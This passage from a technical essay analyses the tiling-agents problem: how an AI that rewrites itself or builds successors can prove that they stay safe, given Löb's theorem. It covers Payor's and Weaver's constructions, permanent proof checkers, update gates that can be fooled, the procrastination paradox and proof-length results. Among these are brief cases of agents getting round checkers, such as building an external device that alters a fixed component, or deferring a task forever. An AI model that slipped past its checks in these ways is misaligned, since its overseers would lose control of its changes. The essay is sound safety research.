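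Condition 3 can't be relaxed in this way. The calculation can include the risk of a failed installation as another term, but it has to assume that T′ is sound. If T′ is the same theory as T, Löb's theorem rules out condition 3. The argument uses condition 3 for only one formula, the one that compares an action with the successor's fallback, but this doesn't help because Löb's theorem applies to each formula separately. If T is stronger than T′, the parent may be able to prove condition 3, but the successor then has a weaker theory to pass on to its own successor.

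Nik Weaver offers a way to use a single theory throughout, the one in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* that proves all its own theorems assertible. Weaver lets an agent act when it can prove that if it acts, then "the goal is achieved" is assertible, or that it is assertible that this is assertible, and so on for some number of repetitions. The number is κ₁ for the first agent, κ₂ for the second, and so on, decreasing by one each time. Suppose the second agent acts only on a proof with κ₂ repetitions. The first agent knows that whatever the second proves is assertible, which adds one repetition and brings the total to κ₁. If it also knows that the second agent will act in some way, it can approve switching that agent on. The second can approve a third for the same reason, and so on without end.

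Ordinary whole numbers can't form an endless descending list. The theory is still consistent if the theory it starts from is, because any one proof uses only finitely many entries on the list, and ordinary numbers can fill those. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified very large number. But the parent proves only that it is assertible that it is assertible, and so on an indefinite number of times, that the goal will be achieved. It never proves that the goal will be achieved. Weaver accepts that the solution is nonstandard and thinks this is probably unavoidable without a fundamental change to the problem.

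### When a proof would come too late

Distance can force a parent to approve its successor's actions in advance. A radio signal takes between about three and twenty-two minutes to travel from Mars to Earth, so a rover that is starting to slide down a slope cannot send a proposed action home and wait for an answer. It can carry its own checker, so that every action still has a checked proof. But nobody on Earth will have seen those proofs when the rover acts, and the decision to launch it relied on the expectation that whatever its checker accepted would be acceptable. A human mission team can hold that expectation without proving it, but an AI parent that must prove the launch meets the specification before launching the rover is in the position that Fallenstein and Soares describe.

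Speed can create the same need even when both machines are in one room. If a controller has to respond within a millisecond and writing a proof takes a second, someone must approve the controller beforehand. If the controller follows a simple enough program, the parent may be able to avoid the Löbian obstacle by proving directly that all the controller's responses are safe, just as engineers might verify the drone's rules of engagement. The obstacle appears when the controller is itself a reasoner and the only reason to trust its responses is that it will have proved something about each of them.

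Approving a new checker always means approving it in advance, because it will judge proofs that don't exist yet. If a successor has written a faster program that accepts exactly the same proofs as the old one, T may well prove that the two programs always agree, and nobody needs to show that T is sound to make the exchange. A new checker that accepts proofs in T+1 is harder to approve. The old checker would accept a proof in T that T+1 is sound, but no such proof exists if T is consistent, because the soundness of T+1 implies the consistency of T.

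### A permanent checker

One reply is that human designers can install a single, permanent checker for T, so that no agent has to endorse a checker. The designers can believe that T is sound for the same reasons that mathematicians believe the theorems of PA, without proving it in T. If T is sound, every action the checker accepts meets the specification, however many times the rest of the system has rewritten itself. Fallenstein and Soares can hardly reject this inference, because they justify their own agent the same way, by reasoning from outside the system that T's theorems are true.

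The reply works wherever the checker stays in place, as in a machine that may rewrite only its search code or a DNA synthesiser with a built-in checker. In such systems no agent installs a checker, so none has to establish condition 3. The designers have avoided the Löbian obstacle by making that decision themselves.

An agent that builds other machines needs an additional rule. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff consider one that divides actions into external and internal. An external action must provably achieve the goal. An internal action, such as changing the agent's own code, must provably leave the agent still following the same rule. The agent can often prove this by reading the new code, without claiming that T is sound. If the rule counts building another checked machine as an internal action, it can cover the Mars rover too.

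Fallenstein and Soares don't regard this as a satisfactory solution, because an agent is part of the world it acts on. An agent that may not change one of its components might build an external device that changes it. They add that an improving AI may eventually want a very different architecture, such as one spread over many computers, with no single part corresponding to the original agent. These difficulties are serious, but they seem to be more about specification and engineering than about logic. Designers could require every action, external or internal, to leave all the checkers intact. They would then have to define "intact" for physical hardware, and the successor would have to prove things about hardware as well as code.

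If the proof checker is permanent, successors can never improve the theory in which they justify their actions. For example, a program might go through all possible texts one by one and shut down a power station's cooling system if it finds a proof in T of 0 = 1. If T is consistent, the program is harmless, but T cannot prove that it is harmless, while T+1 easily can. A system that could upgrade its checker to T+1 could therefore run the program, but a system with a permanent checker for T could not.

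Nobody needs that program, and if T is ZFC, which is enough for almost all ordinary mathematics, a successor may seldom need stronger axioms to justify a single piece of engineering. But a machine with its own checker for T resembles the program, because if T were inconsistent, a bogus proof might get a harmful action past the checker. A permanent checker therefore can't approve building another machine of the same kind on its merits. The designers can permit this by a special rule, but the permission then comes from the rule, not from a proof that the new machine will do no harm.

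Replacing the proof checker with another kind of test doesn't make it safe to keep that test forever. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study gates that read the code of a current program and a proposed replacement and always return a decision. They construct a replacement that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. The gate must therefore either accept a bad update or reject a good one. A proof checker can avoid this problem, because someone can run the replacement, record that it performs well and submit the record as a proof. This doesn't work when the specification says that a program will never do something, because no finite run can establish that.

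Moser and colleagues also consider gates that test programs for a limited time. They construct a series of updates in which the test score rises at every step while the true score falls. The gate measures accurately, but it measures the wrong thing, so repeated use makes the result worse. A permanent checker can fail in the same way, even when T is sound, if its permanent specification only approximates what the designers want.

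Designers could instead allow the gate to change under supervision. Amin describes a tower of interpreters, programs that run other programs, in which each level determines how the level below it works. A change must pass through a gate between two levels, and the upper level stores the policy that the gate applies. The system can modify that policy too, but only through the next gate up. In the working example, the evidence for a change is a proof checked by the kernel of Lean, a widely used proof assistant. A policy can therefore change, but the logic used to justify the change is still Lean's. Amin lists the proof theory of repeated reflection among the open questions.

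## Proposals that require only that later proofs be supplied

A middle position drops the inference that the parent cannot make, from "there will be a proof that this action is acceptable" to "this action is acceptable". The parent approves a successor once it has proved that the successor's later choices will come with valid proofs, and someone outside the system takes responsibility for believing what T proves.

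James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) gives a short construction of this kind. Payor credits the idea to a comment posted thirteen years earlier under the name Giles.

### The chocolate problem

Payor adapts a toy problem from *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, a post by cousin_it. Someone either asks a program whether it would like some chocolate, or gives it the source code of a second program and asks whether it accepts that program as its successor. Saying yes to chocolate stands in for behaving safely. The designers want the program to say yes to chocolate and to accept a wide range of successors, but every later program in the chain must say yes to chocolate too.

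A program is a "winner" if it says yes to chocolate, every successor it accepts says yes, every successor those successors accept says yes, and so on. Any other program is a "loser". Some winners are easy to write. One says yes to chocolate and rejects every successor, so nothing ever improves. Another says yes to chocolate and accepts only exact copies of its own source code, so it rejects even a successor that differs only in the name of a variable.

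A more flexible program, W, says yes to chocolate and accepts Y whenever T proves that Y is a winner. For W to accept a copy of itself, T would have to prove that W is a winner, which requires proving this:

for every Y, □(Y is a winner) → Y is a winner

Let R be a program that refuses chocolate. T refutes "R is a winner", so for R the line above is equivalent to "T does not prove that R is a winner". That statement implies that T is consistent, which T cannot prove if it is consistent. So W rejects its own copy, even though W is a winner if T is sound.

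Löb's theorem sometimes helps programs that reason about each other, which gave cousin_it some hope. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes FairBot, a program that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against opponents whose code it can read. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and by Löb's theorem two FairBots cooperate with each other.

The obvious way to copy this trick fails. Suppose a program X accepts a program Y exactly when PA proves the sentence A, "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". If PA proves A, then X accepts Y, so A is true, because a winner accepts only winners. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □A → A. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves A. The argument works for any Y, so X accepts every program, including R, and is therefore a loser.

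### Payor's definition

Payor's solution is to change what the program has to prove about its successors. Say that X is "good" if:

X says yes to chocolate, and for every Y, if X accepts Y, then □(Y is good)

A new program, N, says yes to chocolate and accepts Y whenever T proves that Y is good. To find out whether N accepts itself, we can put N's own rule into the definition. N is good if:

for every Y, □(Y is good) → □(Y is good)

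The two sides are the same, so T proves this immediately, and N accepts itself.

The definition of "good" refers to itself. The diagonal lemma allows this because "good" appears only inside □, as part of a sentence that T might prove. Without the box, the lemma would not guarantee that such a definition exists, which is why "winner" has to be defined in terms of chains of successors.

A reader objected that the lemma might produce many versions of "good", so that a program using one version would reject programs using another. The reader later withdrew the objection, because Löb's theorem shows that the versions agree. If T proves that two versions agree about every program, then the boxed parts of their definitions are equivalent, and so are the definitions. This reasoning works within T, so T proves "if the agreement is provable, the versions agree". By Löb's theorem, T proves that they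 agree.

Payor considers whether the change is only a disguised way of accepting exact copies. Two results count against this. N accepts every program that W accepts, because whenever T proves that a program is a winner, it also proves that the program is good. N also accepts W itself. W does not accept N, because a proof that N is a winner would show that N never accepts R, and that would again prove T consistent.

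### What an outsider can conclude

An outsider who assumes that T is sound can prove by induction that N's successors will say yes to chocolate, although T's proof that N is good doesn't establish this. Take any chain of programs that starts with N, in which each accepts the next. N is good, so N says yes to chocolate, and T proves that the second program is good. Since T is sound, the second program really is good, so it says yes to chocolate, and T proves that the third program is good. The same reasoning applies to each later program in the chain.

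T cannot carry out this induction itself, because every step goes from "T proves that this program is good" to "this program is good". The outsider makes one assumption about T at the beginning, which covers every later successor, including those nobody has thought of yet.

The position resembles that of designers who install a permanent checker and believe that T is sound. N has more freedom because it can hand over to a program with a completely different design, including a different way of checking proofs, but T stays fixed. N would reject a successor that accepted programs based on proofs in T+1, because T cannot prove that whatever T+1 proves to be good is also provably good in T.

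The outsider also has to assume slightly more about T than W would have required. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) points out that soundness amounts to consistency for theorems of a kind called Π₁, which say that every whole number passes some test that a computer can carry out. "Y is a winner" has this form if the programs always answer, because any counterexample is a finite chain of programs that ends in a refusal. If Y were a loser, running the programs in such a chain would give a proof of that in T. A consistent T therefore never proves that a loser is a winner.

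"Y is good" also contains claims that certain proofs exist, and a consistent theory can prove such claims even when they are false. Let T be PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. If PA is consistent, so is T, by Gödel's theorem. But T proves that a proof of 0 = 1 exists, and therefore that T proves everything, including "R is good". Now let Q be a program that says yes to chocolate and accepts R. T proves that Q is good, so N accepts Q, Q accepts R, and R refuses the chocolate. W, using T, would have rejected Q.

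Nobody would choose that theory on purpose. People who trust PA generally think that what it proves about numbers is true, which is a stronger belief than that PA is consistent, so Payor's extra assumption adds very little to what they already accept.

### A proof that a proof exists

N still rejects some programs that seem perfectly acceptable. Payor's example is a program that accepts Y whenever T proves that a proof of "Y is good" exists. For N to accept this program, T would have to prove:

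for every Y, □□(Y is good) → □(Y is good)

If Y is the chocolate-refusing program R, this becomes the statement that if T proves its own inconsistency, then T is inconsistent. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this statement only if it proves its own inconsistency, which a sound theory doesn't do. So N rejects R.

If T is sound, however, N and the rejected program accept exactly the same successors, because whenever T proves that a proof exists, the proof does exist and N could in principle find it. Someone reasoning outside T can see that the two programs behave alike, but T cannot prove it.

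Proving that a proof exists can be much easier than writing it out. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* describes a machine that has an algorithm for generating a proof of a statement A and a short demonstration that the algorithm works. The proof itself might be astronomically long. The machine can therefore show that A is provable, but it can't act on A until it has generated the proof, which may be impossible in practice.

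One could add a second box to the definition of "good", so that X is good if it is provable that there is a proof that each successor X accepts is good. Payor's rejected program would then count as good, but a program that acts on a proof that there is a proof that a proof exists would not. A third box would admit that program but exclude one with yet another layer of proof. Payor expects difficulties with allowing unlimited nesting, and describes the construction as "brittle" because it depends on adding a box just before another search for proofs. On a personal website updated in 2026, Payor mentions continuing work on models of proof to which Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

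### Counting steps instead of nesting proofs

cousin_it settled on a solution that keeps the claim about chocolate but limits how many steps ahead it applies. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that refuses chocolate, and so on. The new program X accepts chocolate, and it accepts another program Y whenever PA proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X.

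X accepts itself, since no program can lose in fewer steps than itself. It also accepts every program that PA proves to be a winner. To show that X is a winner, cousin_it makes the same outside assumption as Payor, that PA is sound. X can't lose in one step, because it says yes to chocolate. The successors it accepts can't lose in one step either, so X can't lose in two. Its successors therefore can't lose in two steps, so X can't lose in three, and so on.

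Wei Dai, who introduced updateless decision theory, suggested a different rule, under which X would accept Y if PA proves that Y says yes to chocolate and accepts only successors that X would accept. According to cousin_it, the step-counting rule accepts at least one program that this rule rejects.

Benja Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism also relies on counting steps. It adds to T a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number, along with axioms by which φ(κ − 1) is true whenever κ is greater than 0 and T proves φ(κ). An agent acts if it can prove that its action avoids disaster for the next κ steps. When its successor proves the same thing about an action, the agent can conclude that the action avoids disaster for κ − 1 steps, and it adds the one step that it controls itself. Every agent in the chain can therefore use the same theory. An outsider can check that the new axioms are harmless.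 They are trivially true when κ is 0, so T's theorems hold for 0, which makes the axioms true when κ is 1, and so on for each larger number. The method suits goals such as avoiding disaster, where a guarantee that covers one step fewer is still useful.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper also has a construction with descending soundness schemas, in which each agent uses a different theory. Roughly, the theory Tₙ consists of PA and the axiom that if none of the first n texts is a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then everything Tₙ₊₁ proves is true. The nth agent can check those n texts, find no such proof and approve a successor that uses Tₙ₊₁. If ZFC is consistent, this can go on forever. But the theories prove that ZFC is inconsistent, as mentioned earlier, so the agents believe that the sequence stops somewhere. An agent that believes there will be a last successor can always leave a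 task to a later one, so the procrastination paradox returns. And if ZFC is consistent, the theories prove a falsehood, so the outsider has no sound theory on which to base an induction.

### Weaver's rule

Weaver's notion of assertibility handles the case where Payor's program fails. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, "A is assertible" permits any action that A permits, and so does "it is assertible that A is assertible". Because the theory proves its own theorems assertible, a proof that there is a proof of A is as good a reason to act as a proof of A, however many layers of proof there are.

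The theory uses a line-by-line argument about proofs to show that its theorems are assertible. One axiom establishes that all the other axioms are assertible, and further axioms ensure that whatever follows from assertible sentences is itself assertible. So the last line of any proof is assertible. A reasoner using the theory can infer "A is assertible" from A, but not the reverse.

Allowing the reverse step would make the theory inconsistent. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible". If L were true, it would be assertible, which contradicts L. So the theory proves that L is false. With the reverse step, L would be true if it were assertible. Since L is false, L would then not be assertible, which is L itself. For similar reasons, the theory doesn't assume that every sentence about assertibility is either true or false.

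The rule also helps when an action depends on a claim about every number n. A machine may be able to prove that each instance A(n) has a proof but be unable to prove "A(n) holds for every n". Using Weaver's theory, the machine can conclude that the general claim is assertible, and the rule then permits the action.

Weaver's theory proves that its own consistency is assertible. It does so with the trick described earlier, which gives a proof, for each text g, that g is not a proof of 0 = 1. This can seem too easy, because the trick works even if the theory is inconsistent. Weaver also gives a reason from outside the theory to believe that it is consistent. If the arithmetic theory at the base is sound, the enlarged theory never proves a false sentence of arithmetic, and it never proves that such a sentence is assertible, through any number of layers. This can fail if the base theory is consistent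 but not sound. Weaver's example is PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent, the theory that led N to accept Q. With that base, the enlarged theory proves that 0 = 1 is assertible.

Both Payor and Weaver therefore depend on somebody believing that a theory is sound, but with that belief Weaver's rule permits more actions.

### Can the parent be its own outsider?

Human designers can assume that T is sound without proving it, and the parent might seem able to do the same. It would believe that T is sound without making this an axiom of T. When another agent showed it that a proof in T exists, it would accept the conclusion.

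This helps only if the belief affects what the parent does. If the parent's rule for acting stays the same, it approves the same successors as before. If the belief counts as a reason to act, the parent is in effect using T+1. It can then approve successors that act on proofs in T, but not successors that act on the same belief, so each parent again needs a stronger theory than its successor.

In *A cheating approach to the tiling agents problem*, cousin_it gets around this by using the stronger theory for a single decision. In each of a fixed number of rounds, an agent has to answer a mathematical question about what some program outputs and name a successor for the next round. The agent doesn't have time to run the program, but it does have time to find a proof in PA of what the program outputs.

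The agent, A, begins by ignoring the question. It reasons in PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, and searches for the program B that would achieve the highest total score if every copy of A handed its work to B. The search finds a B that looks for a proof in PA, gives the answer it has proved and names A as the successor. If one of B's answers were wrong, PA would prove both that answer and the right one, so the consistency axiom is enough to show that B always answers correctly. The next copy of A also ignores its question while choosing, so it chooses the same B.

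The agent knows in advance how every copy will use the stronger theory, so it never has to trust that theory in a successor. This is why cousin_it suspects that the solution is a roundabout way of accepting exact copies. A reader suggests that the approach might allow some improvements, as long as successors use the stronger theory only in ways their predecessors can predict, but recognises that this could seriously limit self-improvement.

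### Expected utility instead of proof

Demski and colleagues define trust between agents using expected utility instead of proof. One agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other when given the chance. The two agents can be the same machine at different times.

An agent in the model has a policy that specifies a response to every possible observation. Some actions are self-modifications that force the agent to respond in a certain way later. Each self-modification has a harmless double that looks the same from outside. For example, a robot might only pretend to use a soldering iron on its own circuits. The agent follows updateless decision theory, which recommends the response that the agent would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything.

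If the agent chooses its whole policy at once and the outcome depends only on its outward behaviour, it never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof is simple, because for any policy that includes self-modification, another produces the same behaviour without it. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes every decision in one calculation and so never has to trust a later decision.

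They therefore turn to an agent that chooses each response separately, which can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks the agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round and asks again. Two greens earn $10, two reds earn $5 and a mixture earns nothing. If the agent expects to have pressed red in the other round, it presses red again, although two greens would have earned more. It might therefore have good reason to modify itself.

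Their main theorem shows that the agent has no such reason under these assumptions:

- A self-modification forces exactly one later response, which cannot itself be a self-modification.
- A self-modification is worth exactly as much as pretending to make it and then giving the forced response anyway.
- The agent knows that it will follow its own decision rule, without knowing what the rule will recommend.
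- It is certain that its separate choices will coordinate.
- It expects that leaving the later choice to maximisation will do at least as well as any particular response it could name now.

The proof compares modifying with not modifying. By the second assumption, a self-modification is worth the same as pretending and then giving the forced response, which can't be better than the best available pair of responses. By the last three assumptions, the agent expects to choose the later response in that best pair without being forced to, so it gains nothing by modifying itself.

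The final assumption in the list has much the same role as soundness in the arguments about proof. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and they say it almost violates the Vingean principle. The theorem also concerns stability rather than safety, so an agent with a harmful goal could meet all the assumptions and would then have no reason to modify itself either.

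A reader of Payor's post suggests instead adding probability to the chocolate problem directly, by requiring a proof that each handover is very likely to preserve the desired behaviour, with the permitted risk shrinking fast enough to keep the total small. If the first handover had a 1% chance of going wrong and each later one had half the chance of the one before, the total risk over an endless chain would stay below 2%. Payor replies that somebody would still need a reason to trust the probabilities. Payor's best candidate for supplying trustworthy ones is logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that comes to trust its own future estimates in the long run. However, its guarantees allow any finite number of bad estimates along the way, which could include one about a crucial handover.

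*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that Löb's theorem rules out full certification of a successor, and aims instead for approximate trust over a limited period. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that a safety certificate must be recomputed whenever a system changes, and that no general method can guarantee doing so before the change. If the certificate comes afterwards, the new system will have acted without one until then.

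Payor's program avoids that gap because it doesn't hand over until T has proved that the particular successor is good. No method can settle the question for every possible successor, but N doesn't need one, because if it finds no proof, it keeps running and waits for another candidate.

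## From single actions to whole programs and long sequences

People who check a system's actions one at a time usually want the whole run to go well, but valid proofs about separate actions don't guarantee that. Suppose a tank can hold 100 litres, must never overflow and now contains 50. The successor proposes to add 30 litres through one pipe and 30 through another, and attaches to each proposal a proof that 50 + 30 is at most 100. Both proofs are valid, but carrying out both actions would make the tank overflow.

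The fault lies in the specification. Each proof is about a tank containing 50 litres, but after one of the actions it contains 80. If the specification refers to the level when the system acts, the second proposal needs a proof that 80 + 30 is at most 100, and a consistent T cannot prove that. The system must also either take proposals one at a time, updating the level in between, or treat the two pipes as a single action.

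### Invariants

"The tank contains at most 100 litres" is an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every permitted step preserves. It therefore holds after any number of permitted steps, so those steps can't combine to cause the harm it rules out.

An action that keeps the tank from overflowing now may make a later overflow unavoidable. Suppose the tank has one pipe, whose valve can let in 0, 10, 20 or 30 litres a minute. The system can raise the valve to any higher setting at once but can lower it by only one setting each minute. With 60 litres in the tank, letting in 30 brings the level to 90 without an overflow. But at least 20 litres must flow in during the next minute, so the tank then overflows even if the system falls back on closing the valve as fast as possible.

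The invariant therefore has to count the water that nobody can stop any more. After a minute at 30 litres, another 20 and then 10 must follow, 30 in total. After a minute at 20, another 10 must follow, and after a minute at 10 or 0, nothing more has to. The better invariant is that the level plus this unavoidable inflow is at most 100 litres. From 60 litres with the valve closed, the 30-litre setting would give 90 + 30 = 120, so the checker can't accept it. The 20-litre setting would give 80 + 10 = 90, which is within the limit.

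The fallback, closing the valve as fast as possible, always preserves this invariant because it only moves unavoidable water into the tank and leaves the total unchanged. Once the designers have proved this, they know an acceptable next step will always exist, even if the successor never submits another valid proof. For agents that rewrite themselves, Fallenstein and Soares get a similar assurance by requiring the new fallback to be no worse than the old one.

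A rule that seems reasonable for single steps may not guarantee anything about many steps. Amin distinguishes the policy that each modification must satisfy from the guarantee that results from many modifications. In the interpreter example, each change preserves all existing behaviour, so the original programs still work after a thousand changes. A policy that let each change alter 1% of the results would not guarantee this, because a hundred changes could alter all of them.

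Checking each action against an invariant proves, at every stage, that the invariant has held so far. After 500 actions, the designers can combine the 500 accepted proofs and the proof about the fallback into a single proof in T that the invariant still holds. This proof doesn't show that the invariant will hold after every future action, because that depends on proofs nobody has seen yet. To conclude that it will, the designers have to believe, from outside T, that T is sound.

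### One proof for endless actions

The designers could also let an ordinary program control the valve. Each minute, the program adds the level, the inflow a setting would allow and the unavoidable inflow that would follow. It chooses the largest setting for which the total is at most 100.

PA can prove that this program never lets the tank overflow. The invariant holds at the start, and if it holds at one minute, the program's choice makes it hold at the next, so by induction it holds at every minute. This finite proof covers infinitely many actions, and a parent can check it before switching the program on. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because the program compares numbers and the proof does not refer to provability. A successor can therefore submit a whole program of this sort to the checker as a single item.

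Now suppose a different program chooses a setting only when it has found a proof in T that the setting preserves the invariant. When the parent tries the same induction, it can infer from the code only that T proves each chosen setting preserves the invariant. Without the soundness schema, the parent can't conclude that the settings actually do preserve it, so the induction can't get past the first minute.

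So the number of actions doesn't cause the obstacle. In the tank example, the program can easily avoid it by doing the addition itself instead of searching for a proof of the answer, and PA can prove that the addition is done correctly. This approach works wherever a fixed calculation settles whether an action meets the specification, but not for a successor that must judge arbitrary new programs, because no calculation determines in every case whether a program will ever let the tank overflow.

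### The procrastination paradox

An invariant can keep something from ever happening, but it can't by itself make anything happen. If the designers want the tank full but the valve stays shut, the invariant holds forever and the tank stays half empty. Similarly, the agent that wants a button pressed and doesn't care when can wait forever without breaking the condition that a press remains possible, because it can always press later.

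An agent can prove that the button will be pressed and still never press it. Yudkowsky described this problem, the procrastination paradox, in 2013. In Fallenstein and Soares's formal version, pressing is worth 1, waiting is worth whatever the next agent's choice is worth, and the fallback is to press. The next agent either presses, which is worth 1, or waits because it has a proof in T that waiting is worth at least as much. If T contained its own soundness schema, the present agent could trust that proof without seeing it, and so could every later agent. Each agent could then justify waiting by the value of the next agent's choice, even though no agent ever pressed.

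*Naturalistic trust among AIs* illustrates this regress with a mathematician who learned a theorem from her thesis advisor. She has checked that her advisor uses the same system of reasoning and states only what the advisor has proved. The advisor learned the theorem from her own advisor after making the same checks, and so on back through an infinite past. Everyone has a justification for the theorem even though nobody has ever proved it.

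The post concludes that some quantity must fall along such a chain and reach zero at a person who did the work. It finds such a quantity in Weaver's simpler rule, which lets an agent act on a proof that a proof exists, and so on for any number of layers. Suppose each theorem prover displays its results with the number of layers they rely on. If a prover learned a result from another that displayed 1,584, it must display at least 1,585. The number falls at every link back along the chain, so anyone who follows it must eventually reach a prover that proved the result itself. If the provers don't display the number, an agent can't use the result.

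Per-action checking with a sound T avoids the paradox because it requires the proof text. An agent may wait only if it supplies a proof in T that a press will follow, and since T is sound, a press does follow. If pressing is the fallback, an agent without such a proof presses. But if waiting is the fallback, the system can wait forever even if no one has proved anything false. So for a task that must get done, the choice of fallback matters as much as the checker.

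The paradox can also arise without formal proofs. The post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* uses an idealised oracle that answers questions about what programs will probably do, including programs that consult it. Each agent must press unless the oracle gives probability 1 that a later agent will. Suppose the oracle gave a probability below 1 that agent 5 or some later agent presses. The probability for agent 6 onwards would then also be below 1, so agent 5 would have to press, a contradiction. The probability must therefore be 1, and the same argument applies to every agent, so each is free to wait. The oracle's answers are consistent with one another even if no agent ever presses.

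### Does an infinite chain matter?

A reader of that post compares the argument to an induction without a base case. In the argument, each agent gets its reason to trust from its successor, but the trust doesn't start with any agent. This can happen only if the chain of successors never has to end. Another reader doubts that agents could pass responsibility on forever in real life and finds the paradox hard to take seriously.

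A machine in a finite world eventually has a last chance to press a button, so it seems that it can't keep putting off the press forever. *Naturalistic trust among AIs* still gives a reason to care about the infinite case. Ordinary mathematics can describe infinite chains, so if a theory's rules for trust fail on them, the failure can become a formal contradiction in the theory. Its proofs about a finite system, such as a tank, would then be worthless too.

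A reader of the thesis-advisor post suggests another response, which is to give borrowed results less than full probability and demand the actual proof every so many links. If each link has an independent 1% chance of error, the chance that all are sound falls below half after 69 links. Someone who needs the theorem would then have good reason to ask for the proof.

### Deadlines and discounting

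The paradox threatens goals with no deadline, such as "press the button at some time". Designers can prevent this by setting a deadline. They might start a counter at 10, require every wait to lower it by 1, forbid waiting at 0, and make pressing the button the fallback. The button is then pressed after at most ten waits. Programmers use much the same method to prove that a loop will end, by finding a whole number that falls on every pass.

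Discounting makes later rewards count for less. If a press is worth 1 now, ½ at the next moment and ¼ at the one after, no sound theory proves that waiting is as good as pressing. Benja Fallenstein suggested a similar condition for the oracle version, under which sufficiently late actions can have only a small effect on the result. Discounting also changes the goal, however. A commenter on the post asks whether a wonderful civilisation that eventually dies out could ever last long enough to be almost as good as one that lasts indefinitely. Someone who answers no can't express that view with discounted utility.

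Discounting also makes bad choices detectable in finite time. Suppose that each moment's result lies between 0 and 1, and that successive moments have weights 1, ½, ¼ and so on. If an action scores 0 in the first three moments, later moments can add at most ¼ to its total, so it is already worse than a fallback that scored 1 at the first moment. Fallenstein and Soares use this to restate "the action is at least as good as the fallback" as the claim that no such refutation ever occurs.

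### Which promises can pass down an endless chain?

Claims that something never happens are easier to pass from one theory to another, because a false one has a definite counterexample. Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* uses this fact in the endless sequence of true theories mentioned earlier. The construction resembles the one in the 2013 paper, but each theory guarantees only that the next is consistent. Each theory Uₙ in the sequence U₀, U₁, U₂, … consists of PA and one more axiom: if text number n is not a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Uₙ₊₁ is consistent. Uₙ can check that one text, so if ZFC is consistent, Uₙ proves that Uₙ₊₁ is consistent. Uₙ can then prove that if Uₙ₊₁ proves something never happens, such as a computable tank overflowing, it never does.

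The theories become slightly weaker along the chain because no consistent Uₙ proves its own consistency. But their mathematical strength, by a standard measure, stops declining after finitely many steps.

A goal such as "the button will be pressed" requires more than consistency. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, set out which stronger forms of trust can hold along an endless chain. Earlier work by Pakhomov and Walsh found a computable chain of 1-consistent theories in which each proves that the next is 1-consistent. A 1-consistent theory is right whenever it proves that a computation will eventually reach some result. If each agent using such a chain waits only when it finds a proof of a later press within its time limit, and otherwise presses, some agent must fail to find a proof and press the button.

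The next level up, 2-consistency, covers claims such as "from some day on, the tank never leaks again". Pakhomov and Walsh proved that there is no endless computable chain of 2-consistent theories in which each proves the 2-consistency of the next. This explains why the endless chain in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper had to contain false theories. Each of its theories proves the full soundness schema for the next, so if any one were sound, all the later ones would be too, forming the kind of chain that Pakhomov and Walsh ruled out. Łełyk and Walsh find that some chains of 2-consistent theories exist if no computer has to generate the list, but a machine that must work out which theory its successor should use couldn't follow one.

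## How long proofs become when soundness cannot be assumed

Per-action checking never lets the system infer φ just from the fact that φ has a proof. The successor has to supply the proof, which is sometimes too long for anyone to write. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* describes a machine that can show briefly that A has a proof but can't write the proof out. If the machine could assume that its theory is sound, it could conclude A without writing out the proof.

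### A short proof that a long proof exists

Some theorem provers let users infer a sentence once they have proved that it is provable. In 2007 Rob Arthan asked a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics whether there was any theoretical reason to expect this rule to shorten proofs. The logician Robert Solovay replied with an example that makes Weaver's case precise.

In *Reflection Principles and Proof Speed-up*, Solovay (2007) defines a function J by J(0) = 0 and J(n + 1) = 2^J(n). Its next values are 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and J(6) has nearly 20,000 digits. Gödel's coding gives every text a number. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence Φ that PA proves equivalent to "no text numbered below J(1000) is a proof of Φ in PA".

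PA has a short proof of □Φ, the statement that Φ has a proof. If some text numbered below J(1000) is a proof of Φ, then □Φ holds. If none is, checking in PA that each of those texts fails gives a proof of Φ, so □Φ still holds. Solovay puts the number of this proof of □Φ below J(10), a generous limit for such a short argument.

Φ has no proof numbered below J(1000). If it had one, PA could verify that proof and so refute Φ, which would make PA inconsistent. A text numbered J(1000) has about J(999) binary digits, so nobody will write down a proof of Φ. The choice of J doesn't matter much. If PA proves that a function f is computable for every input, then some theorem's own smallest proof has a number greater than f(m), where m is the number of the smallest proof that the theorem is provable.

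Suppose a program checks the texts numbered below J(1000) in order and opens a valve if it finds a proof of Φ. If PA is consistent, the valve stays shut. The successor can prove in a paragraph that "the valve never opens" has a proof, but it can't submit the proof itself, so the system uses its fallback. Weaver's rule would let the program run, because under it a proof of □A permits whatever a proof of A permits.

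A more realistic specification removes the difficulty. A computer that checked a billion billion texts a second would need about 40,000 years to check every text of up to 100 binary digits. Any proof of Φ ends with Φ, which takes more than 100 digits to write. So there is a short proof that the valve stays shut for 40,000 years.

Koskensilta (2007), in another reply to Arthan, gives an example that doesn't need a sentence about its own proofs. PA proves the consistency of any part of itself that uses only axioms up to a fixed complexity. Suppose the limit is F(n), where F grows very fast. A general argument shows that, for every n, PA can prove this part consistent. A reasoner that may assume soundness can then conclude that the part is consistent, while any other reasoner has to calculate F(n) and carry out a tedious induction.

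### Stronger theories and shorter proofs

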